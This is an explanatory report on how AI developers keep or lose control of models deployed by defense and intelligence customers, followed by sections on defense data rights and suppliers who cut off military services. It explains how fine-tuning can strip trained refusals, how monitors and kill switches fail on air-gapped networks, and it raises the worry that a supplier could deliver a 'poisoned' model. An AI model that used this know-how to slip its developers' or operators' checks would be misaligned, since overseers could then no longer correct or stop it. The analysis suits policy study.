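# Government customers' resistance to developer control over deployed AI models

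## How a developer can control a model after a government has it

Defense ministries, intelligence agencies and other state customers now buy AI models from private companies, and many object to any arrangement that lets the company restrict, change or switch off a model they depend on. In some places, such as Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, the company has already lost most of that power. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that three nuclear laboratories share, according to its announcement *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. In May 2025 a company representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of a model called o3, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear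 supercomputer*. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it. By late August the laboratory was running o3 on a classified network for research that was to include the aging of plutonium (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, so OpenAI cannot remotely read the scientists' questions or shut the model down.

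Who decides what such a model may do, and who can stop it, depends on the developer's means of control and on where the model runs.

### The means of control

A usage policy is a set of contractual rules on what customers may do with a model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to a looser policy for the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) than for its commercial customers. The Pentagon's version allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. As with any contract term, the developer has to learn of a breach before it can complain, sue or end the contract. Anthropic cannot see what users type on the Pentagon's systems, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross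 Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the policy there as a purely contractual limit.

A developer can build some of the same limits into the model through training. It rewards the model for declining certain requests, and the tendency to decline becomes part of the weights, so every copy has it. These limits work without a connection to the developer or staff on site. But they are imprecise, because the text of a request is often the only evidence of who is asking and why. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service to the agency's work.

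Government customers therefore bargain over refusals before delivery. Anthropic built a separate line of models for classified work, which it introduced in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that these models refuse less often when a user gives them classified material. According to records described in Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". After delivery, the developer has to supply a new model to make refusals stricter, but a customer with full access to the weights can weaken them with a modest amount of further training.

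Filters and monitoring run outside the model. Developers commonly use classifiers, smaller models that score each prompt and answer for signs of forbidden use and can block an exchange or flag it for human review. Because a classifier is separate, the developer can retrain it to catch new ways of evading it without changing the main model. OpenAI relies heavily on this layer in its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company runs the "safety stack" itself, updates the classifiers, and keeps engineers and researchers with security clearances involved. OpenAI argues that this protects its limits better than a usage policy alone. That seems right if someone at OpenAI sees what the classifiers detect and is free to act on it. Claude Gov has a much weaker monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but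 cannot interrupt the model, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

A developer that serves a model over a network can also cut off access by disabling the customer's account, so that the next request fails. This is the simplest form of remote disablement, the ability to switch off a delivered product, often called a kill switch. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Cutting off access works only while requests pass through a machine controlled by the developer or a partner acting for it. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it had no such switch for models the Pentagon had deployed, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported.

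Withholding the next trained version of a model takes longer to hurt the customer. The customer's current model still works as well as it did when delivered, but other countries and agencies move to better ones. A developer can also change what the next version will do, for instance by training it to refuse more, but the change reaches the customer only if it installs that version.

A license key, common in ordinary software, is a code that a program checks before it starts, either by contacting the supplier's server or by comparing an expiry date with the computer's clock. A key with an expiry date can work without any connection, so it is one of the few devices that could stop a model on an isolated network. But the key guards only the software that runs the model, so a customer with a readable copy of the weights can load them into other software. To prevent this, a supplier would have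 to encrypt the weights and keep the decryption key inside hardware that the customer cannot open. Few defense customers would welcome a component that may expire during an operation.

### Five forms of deployment

When a model runs on the developer's servers, the customer sends prompts over the internet and receives answers. The developer holds the only copies of the model and can use every instrument described above.

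Many agencies and companies instead reach models through a commercial cloud partner. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to several developers' models through a service named Bedrock. It runs each developer's models in accounts that the developer cannot enter, and it does not share prompts or answers with the developer, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Amazon monitors use itself, and its automated systems may look for breaches of the developers' policies as well as its own, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Some developers make human review by Amazon a condition of access to their models, but AWS's *Data retention* specifies that even then the developer does not see the content. Amazon also manages customers' subscriptions to other companies' models, according to AWS, so a developer that wants to cut off one customer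 needs Amazon's help. These rules apply to Amazon's commercial and European services, and contracts for classified work may differ.

An air-gapped government cloud is a data center on a network with no connection to the internet or to the supplier. Someone carries the model in, the customer or its contractor tests it, and staff with clearances run it from then on. Los Alamos has a similar arrangement on its own supercomputer. It is less clear whether OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon fits this description, because it covers classified environments but has OpenAI running and updating classifiers there. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how those updates enter a classified network or whether the Pentagon may refuse them.

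A device in the field, such as a drone or a vehicle, carries the model on board because distance or enemy jamming may break its link to a data center. OpenAI excluded such devices from its agreement, arguing that models on them could power autonomous lethal weapons and that a cloud-only model cannot. This argument holds for a weapon that must choose its target without a link, but it is weaker for a weapon that stays connected, because a model in a distant data center can still send it instructions.

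Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and run them, subject to a license. The developer does not know who has a copy.

| Means of control | Developer's own servers | Commercial cloud partner | Air-gapped government cloud | Device in the field | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Survives: the developer can see breaches and act | Survives, but the partner does the watching | On paper: the developer cannot see use | On paper: the developer cannot see use | License terms only: the users are unknown |
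| Trained refusals | Survive | Survive | Survive unless someone retrains the weights | Survive unless someone retrains the weights | Weak: any user can retrain the weights |
| Filters and monitoring | Survive: the developer runs and updates them | Survive in part: the partner runs them | Depend on the customer, who controls what leaves the network | Mostly lost: little spare computing power and no steady link | Lost: the user can leave them out |
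| Cutting off access | Survives, with immediate effect | Survives through the partner | Lost: no connection | Lost, unless the device needs to call the supplier | Lost: copies are already out |
| Withholding or changing updates | Survives: the developer can swap models itself | Survives, though the partner hosts the old version | Survives for future versions that the customer installs | Survives for future versions that the customer installs | The developer can only stop publishing new versions |
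| License key | Unnecessary: the account does the same job | Unnecessary: the subscription does the same job | Possible with an expiry date and encrypted weights | Possible with an expiry date and encrypted weights | Lost: the weights are readable |

On an air-gapped network, then, a developer usually keeps what it settled before delivery, plus its say over the next model.

### Why a model update replaces the whole model

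The developer's control over the next model matters more than it would with ordinary software. A patch to an ordinary program changes some of the instructions engineers wrote and leaves the rest alone, and a careful customer can compare the two versions to see what changed. A model has no line of code that governs, say, its answers about pathogens. Training adjusts billions of weights together, and each weight affects answers on many unrelated subjects. To change the behavior, the developer trains again and delivers a new set of weights to replace the old one. The District Court noted that a new Claude model completely replaces its predecessor. A developer can often save money by starting from the old weights and training only briefly, but the result is still a different model, and a correction on one subject may change its answers on another.

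A deployed model does not change by itself, and the developer cannot quietly adjust it, so its faults remain until a replacement arrives. Every replacement needs testing from the beginning. Cloud companies and the Pentagon run security tests on each new Claude model, then give it realistic prompts and compare its answers with earlier baselines and human answers. Anthropic does not supervise the tests. They give the customer a real chance to reject a bad model, but they only sample its behavior, so they could miss a fault triggered by one rare phrase.

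### Stop capability and stop authority

A government that has taken a model out of its developer's reach must also be able to stop it. This practical ability, called stop capability, has four parts. Someone must find every copy, including backups, test installations and copies inside contractors' products. Someone must reach each copy, over a network or in person. That person must be able to shut it down, which in practice requires administrator's rights or access to the power supply. And someone must confirm that the model has stopped and that nobody has restarted it from a backup.

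A developer can do all of this quickly on its own servers. At Los Alamos, OpenAI knows where it delivered the weights but can do little else, so the rest is up to the laboratory's operators.

Stop authority is the legal or command right to order that a model be halted, whether or not the means to halt it exist. OpenAI says it could terminate its Pentagon contract if the government broke the terms. Where OpenAI runs part of the system, it may also be able to stop the model itself. A developer with the same clause could end its contract for a model on an air-gapped network, but the model could keep running. A technician at the console can stop the model but has no right to do so without an order.

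On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to drop its last two limits on military use. Several civilian agencies acted within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access at once, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the AI service it runs for other agencies, and leaders at the Department of Homeland Security called for firewall blocks. The Pentagon gave its components 180 days to remove the products from their systems. In September it was still moving classified work to other models, with October as the target, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The delay suggests that a military finds it hard to give up a model its staff use every day, but it is poor evidence of how long a halt takes, because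 a court had suspended the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic for most of that time and the Pentagon wanted replacements in place first.

### What buyers object to

Buyers raise three objections to developer control, and each concerns different instruments.

One concern for government customers is that the supplier may fail them in a crisis. Armed forces plan and train around the tools they have, so losing one during an operation can leave them worse off than if they had never had it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a March 2026 memorandum that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behavior during fighting. Even without hostile intent, a supplier's bankruptcy or a long outage would cut off a model that runs on its servers. On an air-gapped network, the risk is limited to the next update. The government's lawyers later narrowed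 their argument in the Anthropic case to this risk, saying that the company might deliver a "poisoned" model.

Buyers also object that an unelected company may overrule lawful orders. Voters can remove the officials who answer for the use of force, but not a company's executives. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a February 2026 post that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives." This objection applies even without a kill switch, because a usage policy or a trained refusal also lets the company's judgment restrict an officer's lawful use of the model, even if the company never learns of it. The day before Hegseth's post, Anthropic had said publicly that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, and that its two limits covered uses that were beyond what the technology could do safely or that threatened democratic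 values. A customer can test the safety claim, which is about engineering, but Hegseth was objecting to the part about values.

The remaining objection is that a foreign state may act through the supplier. In 2010, Congress let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers because it worried that a globalized computer industry exposed military systems to attack. The statute concerns an adversary who might sabotage a national security system or plant an unwanted function in it. Governments outside the United States have a similar worry about American companies, which the U.S. government could order to suspend a service or hand over data. A developer's sincere promise does little to reassure such a buyer, because the buyer distrusts the government that can give the developer orders. Running the model where the developer cannot carry out such an order helps more, although the buyer still depends on the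 same company and the same government for the next version.

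## Technical data rights and the right to repair in defense procurement

Armed forces learned to distrust dependence on suppliers through their experience with engines and aircraft, long before they bought AI models. In a 2019 essay for the *New York Times*, the Marine Corps officer Elle Ekman recalled that a contract required a maintenance unit in Okinawa to ship engines to contractors in the United States for repairs that took months. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Tim Sheehy, a Republican, have campaigned to change such contracts. In a letter to the leaders of the armed services committees, they cited Ekman's essay alongside work by the research organization RAND and the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel.

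The right-to-repair campaign concerns technical data rights, which are the government's rights to use, change and share the designs and software of the products it buys. An army that owns an engine may still have no right to show the engine's drawings to another repair shop.

### Who paid for development

Under US law, most of these rights depend on who paid to develop the item. The Pentagon's procurement rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), apply that test separately to technical data and to software. The standard clause for noncommercial products, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Rights in Technical Data—Other Than Commercial Products or Commercial Services* (2023), defines technical data as recorded scientific or technical information, including software manuals but not software itself.

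With unlimited rights, the government may use, change and publish the data for any purpose, and let anyone else do the same. It gets these rights when public money paid for all of the development. The Code of Federal Regulations clause *Rights in technical data—Noncommercial items* (2022) also gives it unlimited rights in some kinds of data no matter who paid, including data needed to install, operate and maintain the item, but not the detailed manufacturing or process data needed to make it.

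When the government and a contractor both pay for development, the government receives "government purpose rights" in the technical data. It may use the data itself and share them with other companies for government work, including competition for the next contract, but those companies may not use them for commercial sales. The rights become unlimited after five years unless the parties agree on another period.

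If the company paid for all the development, the government receives only limited rights in technical data. A Pentagon rulemaking in vLex's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplements* describes these as essentially a license for in-house use. According to the law firm Foster Garvey, another company may see the data only in a few situations, such as emergency repair and overhaul. The equivalent for software is restricted rights, which allow the government to run the program on one computer at a time, keep backup copies, modify the program, and let a service contractor correct faults under conditions of secrecy.

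The government has no standard clause for commercial software. An agency takes the license the seller customarily offers the public, unless the terms conflict with federal procurement law or fail to meet the agency's needs. For technical data on commercial products, the government receives rights close to limited rights, and the law presumes that the seller developed such products at private expense.

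The funding test is more favorable to contractors than it appears. The rules count research charged to a company's general overhead as privately funded, even though the Pentagon helps pay for that overhead through contract prices. The test also applies to each separable part, so a contractor can restrict data on a privately developed circuit board inside a publicly funded radar. The contractor must list its restrictions and mark the data, and the two sides may negotiate different terms.

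The Pentagon replaced this part of the DFARS on February 1, 2026. *Restructured, Streamlined, Ready*, a webinar on the changes, described them largely as consolidation and plainer language. The Pentagon could not abolish the funding test in the new text, found in the Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, because Congress wrote it into statute.

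### What the Pentagon did not buy with the F-35

Rights to technical data are of little use if the buyer never ordered the data. The best-documented case is Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter. The Pentagon originally planned to leave most of the aircraft's upkeep to contractors for its whole life, so it did not obtain much of the technical data its own depots would need. In *F-35 Aircraft* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that in March 2023 the US fleet could perform at least one of its missions only about 55 percent of the time, far below the program's goals. More than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair. GAO estimated that operating and maintaining the fleet over its life would cost about $1.3 trillion.

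GAO listed missing technical data among the causes, along with the program's delay in setting up repair work at military depots and shortages of spare parts and training. It also found that the Pentagon had not worked out which data it would need to take over more of the work, or what the data would cost. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, said in May 2023 that failing to obtain the data had been a serious mistake.

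The mistake is expensive to correct later. While several companies compete for a contract, each has a reason to offer its data cheaply. Once the aircraft is in service, only one company has the data, and it can charge what it likes or refuse to sell.

### The repair campaign in Congress

On April 30, 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Army to seek right-to-repair terms in its existing contracts and to include them in all new ones. The order covered maintenance tools, software and technical data, and required the Army to preserve companies' intellectual property. Companies with existing contracts could still refuse to add the terms.

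Both chambers of Congress then put repair language in their versions of the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy. Fox News reported that the White House supported the reform, which would have required contractors to give the Pentagon the data it needs to do its own repairs. Contractors lobbied against it. According to Roll Call (2025), Warren called one industry group's opposition "dangerous and misguided" and asked how much its members earned from military repairs. The final bill dropped most of the repair language, according to Defense Daily's *‘Right To Repair’ Reforms Mostly Stripped From Final FY ‘26 NDAA*. The act did require the Pentagon to identify where it lacks data and to negotiate with contractors over the gaps. Its other changes could lead the Pentagon to ask to buy government purpose rights in commercial products, according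 to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

The campaign resumed in June 2026 with a broader proposal from Representatives Maggie Goodlander, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican. Goodlander's *Amendment to H.R. 8800* (2026) would reverse the default by giving the Pentagon government purpose rights in all technical data and software delivered to it, unless the contractor proved by clear and convincing evidence that it was entitled to tighter terms. A contractor that failed to list each item and document the private funding behind it would lose its claim. In wartime, an agency could release even detailed manufacturing data for maintenance if the original supplier could not meet the military's needs.

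The House Armed Services Committee adopted the amendment in a vote that did not follow party lines, unlike most votes in the 14-hour session, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Mike Rogers, the committee's Republican chairman, opposed the amendment as too broad, according to *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY2027 NDAA with Military Right-To-Repair Provisions*, from the Intellectual Property Owners Association, a trade group. The amendment is now Section 861 of the House bill. Section 804 of the Senate bill has the same default but covers only noncommercial products, according to Defense Daily. Field (2026) wrote in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate text does not address how the rights would apply to subcontractors.

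Neither provision was law in late October 2026. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 on July 22, eight days after a motion to take up the Senate version failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Disputes unrelated to repair held the bills up. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that Democrats objected to the war in Iran and that House Republicans had attached a voter-identification measure. In September the watchdog group POGO thought that negotiators might have to work from the Senate committee's text without a debate in the full Senate. Negotiators were reconciling the two versions in early October, and on October 28 *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (Jovovic, 2026) reported that lawmakers still had to balance military access against industry's fears.

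Robertson (2026) judged in *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights* that a repair provision would probably survive. Both chambers had approved repair language in 2025 too, but it was removed in the final negotiations.

### Industry's objections and the replies

In a letter of September 1, 2026, IPO (2026) and fourteen other associations argued that the provisions have little to do with repair. They wrote that the government already receives service manuals, troubleshooting guides and parts lists with unlimited rights, while the bills would also cover the process settings and tooling designs that a rival needs to start its own production line. As a result, they argued, a company that had paid for its own technology might decline to sell to the Pentagon or sell it an older version. They thought the risk was greatest for startups whose value rests on a single technology.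 They also said that commercial firms have never had to keep the funding records the bills would demand, and that the Pentagon would pay for rights it does not use. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) endorsed a milder House provision, which would create a mediation body and an ombudsman for intellectual property disputes.

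Senator Elizabeth Warren argues that contractors are protecting their repair income. *Warren, Sheehy Statement on Right to Repair Win in Senate* (2026), published by her office, lists the White House, the defense secretary and the Army secretary among the two senators' supporters. Robertson reported that some intellectual property scholars disagreed with industry and argued that the provisions would protect trade secrets.

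The associations are right that a mechanic seldom needs a factory's process settings. But their point about manuals holds better in law than in practice, since F-35 mechanics lacked data years after the aircraft entered service. The Pentagon is already free to negotiate for more, but that freedom helps least after it has committed to one product. Government purpose rights keep rivals from using the data in commercial markets, which gives real protection to a company with many civilian customers but not to one that sells mainly to the Pentagon.

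### Applying the categories to an AI model

The DFARS data-rights categories were not written with model weights in mind. The DFARS defines software as programs and the related material needed to recreate them, and excludes databases. Weights resemble a database because they are only numbers, but a model cannot run without them. The classification matters because limited rights in data and restricted rights in software permit different uses. A careful contract would specify which applies. In practice, most leading models are commercial products, so the developer's license governs their use. A customer that accesses a model over a network also receives no copy in which to hold rights.

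Suppose the Army pays a contractor $5 million to turn a commercial model into an assistant for helicopter mechanics. The contractor licenses the model's weights from its developer and installs them on an Army network. The Army supplies ten years of repair records, which the contractor's staff use to write 20,000 sample questions with answers. They set aside 2,000 as a test and use the rest to fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrow subject). They do this with software that the contractor already owned and does not deliver to the Army.

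Most of the results are easy to classify. The Army owned the repair records from the start, and the contractor may use them only as the contract permits. Public money paid for all the questions and answers, so the Army should have unlimited rights in them if the contract requires their delivery. In this example, the mechanics' prompts and the model's logs stay on the Army's network. If the developer ran the model on its own servers, the Army would need a contract term to get them back. This is one reason the General Services Administration's draft AI clause includes ownership terms.

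The tuned weights are a harder case. One fine-tuning method leaves the original model unchanged and produces an adapter, a small file of extra numbers that works alongside it. The Army paid for the entire adapter and has a strong claim to unlimited rights in it. It could give the adapter to a rival contractor, but the contractor would need its own license for the same base model to use it.

The other method changes the base weights. The developer's investment and the Army's $5 million then both go into the same weights, and nobody can separate them. The Army could call this mixed funding and claim government purpose rights. The developer would answer that its customers routinely fine-tune models, and that federal rules still treat a product as commercial after a customary modification. The developer probably has the better argument. The contractor could not pass on more rights than the developer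 had licensed to it, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) it may not use its power to award subcontracts as leverage to obtain a supplier's technical data rights.

| Part | Who paid | Likely rights | Keep? | Modify? | Hand to a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Developer | Commercial license | For the license term | If the license allows | No |
| Adapter | Army | Unlimited | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it needs the base model |
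| Fully retuned weights | Both | In dispute | For the license term, at least | If the license allows | Only if the Army wins the dispute |
| Repair records | Army | The Army's own | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless they contain another company's data |
| Sample questions and test set | Army | Unlimited, once delivered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts and logs | Army | Set by contract | Yes, on its own network | Yes | Usually |
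| Tuning software | Contractor | None without delivery | No | No | No |
| Developer's training data | Developer | None without delivery | No | No | No |

The Senate's version of the 2027 provision would change little here because it excludes commercial products. The House version would cover them, according to the associations' letter, so the developer would have to prove that private money paid for its base weights. A company that raised billions from investors can prove this in substance, but it would have to do so item by item, in the form the Pentagon requires. If it failed, the government might be able to give the weights to a competitor for government work. Both versions cover only what a company delivers, so a developer worried about this could stop handing over copies and sell access from its own servers instead, which would leave the Pentagon more dependent on the developer than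 before.

### Why data rights do not let a buyer repair a model

Industry's distinction between repairing a product and manufacturing it is hard to apply to AI. A mechanic with the right manual can repair a helicopter by finding and replacing the worn part, but a model has no such part, and correcting it means training it again. The documents that would count as a model's maintenance data, such as installation guides, explain only how to run it.

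A buyer that holds the weights and may modify them can still adapt the model. If the Army bought a new helicopter, another contractor could fine-tune the assistant on the new manuals, provided the license allowed it. But the 2,000 test questions cover only helicopter repair, so they would miss side effects on other subjects, and the Army did not buy the developer's broader tests.

Some faults come from a model's original training, and further tuning may only hide them. To remove such a fault with confidence, the Army would have to train a new base model. That requires the developer's training data, some of which the developer may have licensed from other companies on terms that forbid sharing it. It also requires training software, thousands of specialized chips and experienced staff, none of which a data-rights clause provides. An open-weight model would remove the licensing obstacle but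 leave the others.

The Army's rights would help it more if it decided to change suppliers. It could give another developer the repair records and sample questions to tune its own model, then use the 2,000 test questions to see which assistant gives mechanics better answers.

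## Suppliers that limited or withdrew military services, 2018 to 2025

Between 2018 and 2025, three American technology companies limited or ended their work for a military customer, and defense buyers began to see a supplier's ethics policy as a warning that the service might not last. A buyer still has an aircraft if its repair data is missing, but a satellite link or cloud service works only while the supplier keeps running it.

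Google declined to renew a contract but honored it until it ended. Microsoft enforced terms of service that its customer had already accepted, after finding some evidence of a breach. SpaceX reportedly interrupted a service during a battle. A supplier with technical control of a service can interrupt it without waiting for a contract to expire or for the customer to breach its terms, and the customer may learn of the interruption when its equipment stops working.

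### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon program that uses AI to analyze drone video. Google signed on in September 2017 to supply AI tools for it, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The company described its role as non-offensive, but thousands of its employees signed a protest letter arguing that the military could easily use the same technology in lethal operations.

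On June 1, 2018, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would complete the 18-month contract and let it lapse in March 2019, which gave the Pentagon about nine months' notice. Google did not accuse the Pentagon of a breach or switch anything off. The Intercept (2018) reported that the company had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts.

The Pentagon continued Project Maven without Google, which had been one of several subcontractors. The main contractor was ECS Federal, according to Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven*. Other firms, including the data-analysis company Palantir, took up the work, and Maven grew into one of the military's main AI systems. The Pentagon lost Google's engineers but could keep using the open-source software that Google had said it was providing.

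People still disagree about how close Google's work came to the use of force. Software that identifies vehicles in video can help a commander avoid a convoy or bomb it, and Google had no say in how the military used the software.

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, switched on its Starlink satellite internet service in Ukraine in February 2022, within hours of a public request from a Ukrainian minister. Soldiers soon relied on it to talk to commanders, aim artillery and fly drones. Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals by April 2025. Poland bought about half of them and paid for their subscriptions, so Ukraine often used the service without being the paying customer.

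The most serious interruption came around September 30, 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Musk had instructed a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, in southern Ukraine. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, according to the Reuters investigation, carried by Insurance Journal (2025). The troops had no warning, and surveillance drones lost their connections. Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon for an explanation but learned little. A Ukrainian military official said the outage caused an attempt to encircle Russian troops at the town of Beryslav to fail, though Ukraine later retook the town.

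Much about the episode is still disputed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error, and Musk had written a few months earlier that the company would never do such a thing. One Ukrainian signals specialist recalled an outage of several hours, while a drone expert elsewhere in the south recalled several days. The three sources believed that Musk feared Russian nuclear retaliation, a fear that some US officials shared at the time.

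Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson told a better-known story in 2023, that Musk had ordered Starlink to disable coverage in Crimea before a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to extend it, and Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed. By Musk's account, SpaceX declined to extend its service but did not withdraw any. The result for the planned attack may have been much the same, but a buyer can plan around the lack of a service it has never had.

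SpaceX also restricted how Ukraine could use Starlink in areas where the service was available. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, said in February 2023 that SpaceX had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink for offensive purposes and had taken steps to prevent it. She did not describe those steps. The company can limit coverage by area and limit how fast a terminal can move while staying connected. Later in 2023, the Pentagon signed a contract with SpaceX to pay for service in Ukraine. Quilty Space, a research firm, put the contract's value at $537 million.

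The contract did not settle who controlled the service. In mid-October 2026, new speed limits disrupted Starshield, the military version of Starlink, without warning. One Ukrainian corps reported that drones flying at 110 to 120 kilometers an hour lost their connection for 10 to 20 seconds at a time (The Record, *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*). The drones stayed in the air but were harder to control, and flying them more slowly exposed them to Russian fire. At least one unit cancelled missions. Connections improved within days, and Ukrainian officials said on October 24 that the speed limits were gone. In November, however, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told European leaders of further limits (Jewett, 2026, *Ukraine Reports More Restrictions to Starshield Access*).

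Nobody has admitted ordering the October limits. Musk wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield, and that any limits come from the US military and ultimately the president. Administration officials denied involvement, but *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cited sources who contradicted their denial. Nine senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the disruption, but the inspector general declined, calling it a contractual matter (ABC News, *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine*, 2026).

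Musk acknowledged limiting the civilian service. He wrote that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using it for offensive drone strikes and that SpaceX had closed the loophole. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelenskyy, replied that such strikes were impossible because civilian terminals on drones already cut out above 70 to 90 kilometers an hour in Ukraine and did not work in Russia at all (ABC News, *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service*, 2026). The terms do not clearly support Musk. A passage quoted in Silverman's *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (2026) states that Starlink is "not designed or intended" for use with offensive or defensive weaponry. This describes the product's purpose but does not plainly forbid any use, and it covers defensive weapons as well as offensive ones, although Musk considers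 defensive use acceptable.

After the outage in 2022, Ukraine had no comparable service, so its ministers praised Musk publicly and kept using Starlink. By October 2026 it was trying to build a substitute. A Ukrainian company and a Danish one tested the first satellite for a Ukrainian network that month, and the defense ministry agreed with the Finnish companies ICEYE and Nokia to explore another. Neither will replace Starlink soon. The test satellite reached orbit on a SpaceX rocket (Averre, 2026, *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*).

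### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On August 6, 2025, the *Guardian* and two Israeli partners, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft announced a review nine days later and said its standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

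Microsoft's privacy commitments made the review difficult. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had not opened any of the Israeli defense ministry's files. Investigators instead examined Microsoft's own accounts, internal documents and messages. They found evidence that supported parts of the *Guardian*'s reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments.

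On September 25, 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It continued its other work for Israel, such as cybersecurity. Microsoft was enforcing an existing rule, but it also cut off a service during a war.

The unit had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands before Microsoft's decision. Intelligence sources told the *Guardian* that the transfer took place within days of its first article and that the unit planned to put the recordings on Amazon's cloud, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon commented. The unit therefore had seven weeks between the article and Microsoft's decision in which to leave, whether or not Microsoft intended this.

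Microsoft never looked at the recordings, so it could establish how much storage the ministry used but not what the files contained. The withdrawal did not satisfy the company's critics. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups urged it to suspend any further business that contributed to abuses by Israeli authorities. In June 2026 Microsoft announced stricter human rights checks on contracts with security agencies worldwide and new channels for employees to report concerns, according to *After the storm over the IDF and 8200* (Edelson, 2026). A defense buyer could reasonably expect more reviews of this kind.

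### How AI developers' military policies changed

While these disputes were making buyers wary, AI developers were mostly loosening their rules on military use.

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, days after Greene's announcement about Maven, and pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The pledge allowed other military work, and in 2022 Google won a place on a large Pentagon cloud contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Google removed both pledges on February 4, 2025, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. In the new principles, Google promises due diligence to align its work with "user goals, social responsibility" and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech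 Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) dismissed the reference to human rights as almost meaningless. Google's executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses. That month the company deleted the phrase but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted to allow national security work such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril to improve defenses against drones, and in June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

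Other developers made exceptions for governments they trusted. In June 2024, Anthropic began letting selected agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, and it later reduced its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude to the two that caused the 2026 dispute. Meta's license for its open-weight Llama models barred military use, but in November 2024 the company exempted US national security agencies and their contractors.

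Commercial pressure had pushed policies toward what the Pentagon wanted, so a company that refused a military use in 2018 might well accept it in 2025. But each company had rewritten its rules by itself, on its own schedule, and could tighten them again in the same way. A buyer planning to use a system for ten years has reason to give more weight to the risk of tighter rules, unless its contract freezes the policy in force at signing.

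### How far the cases apply to AI models

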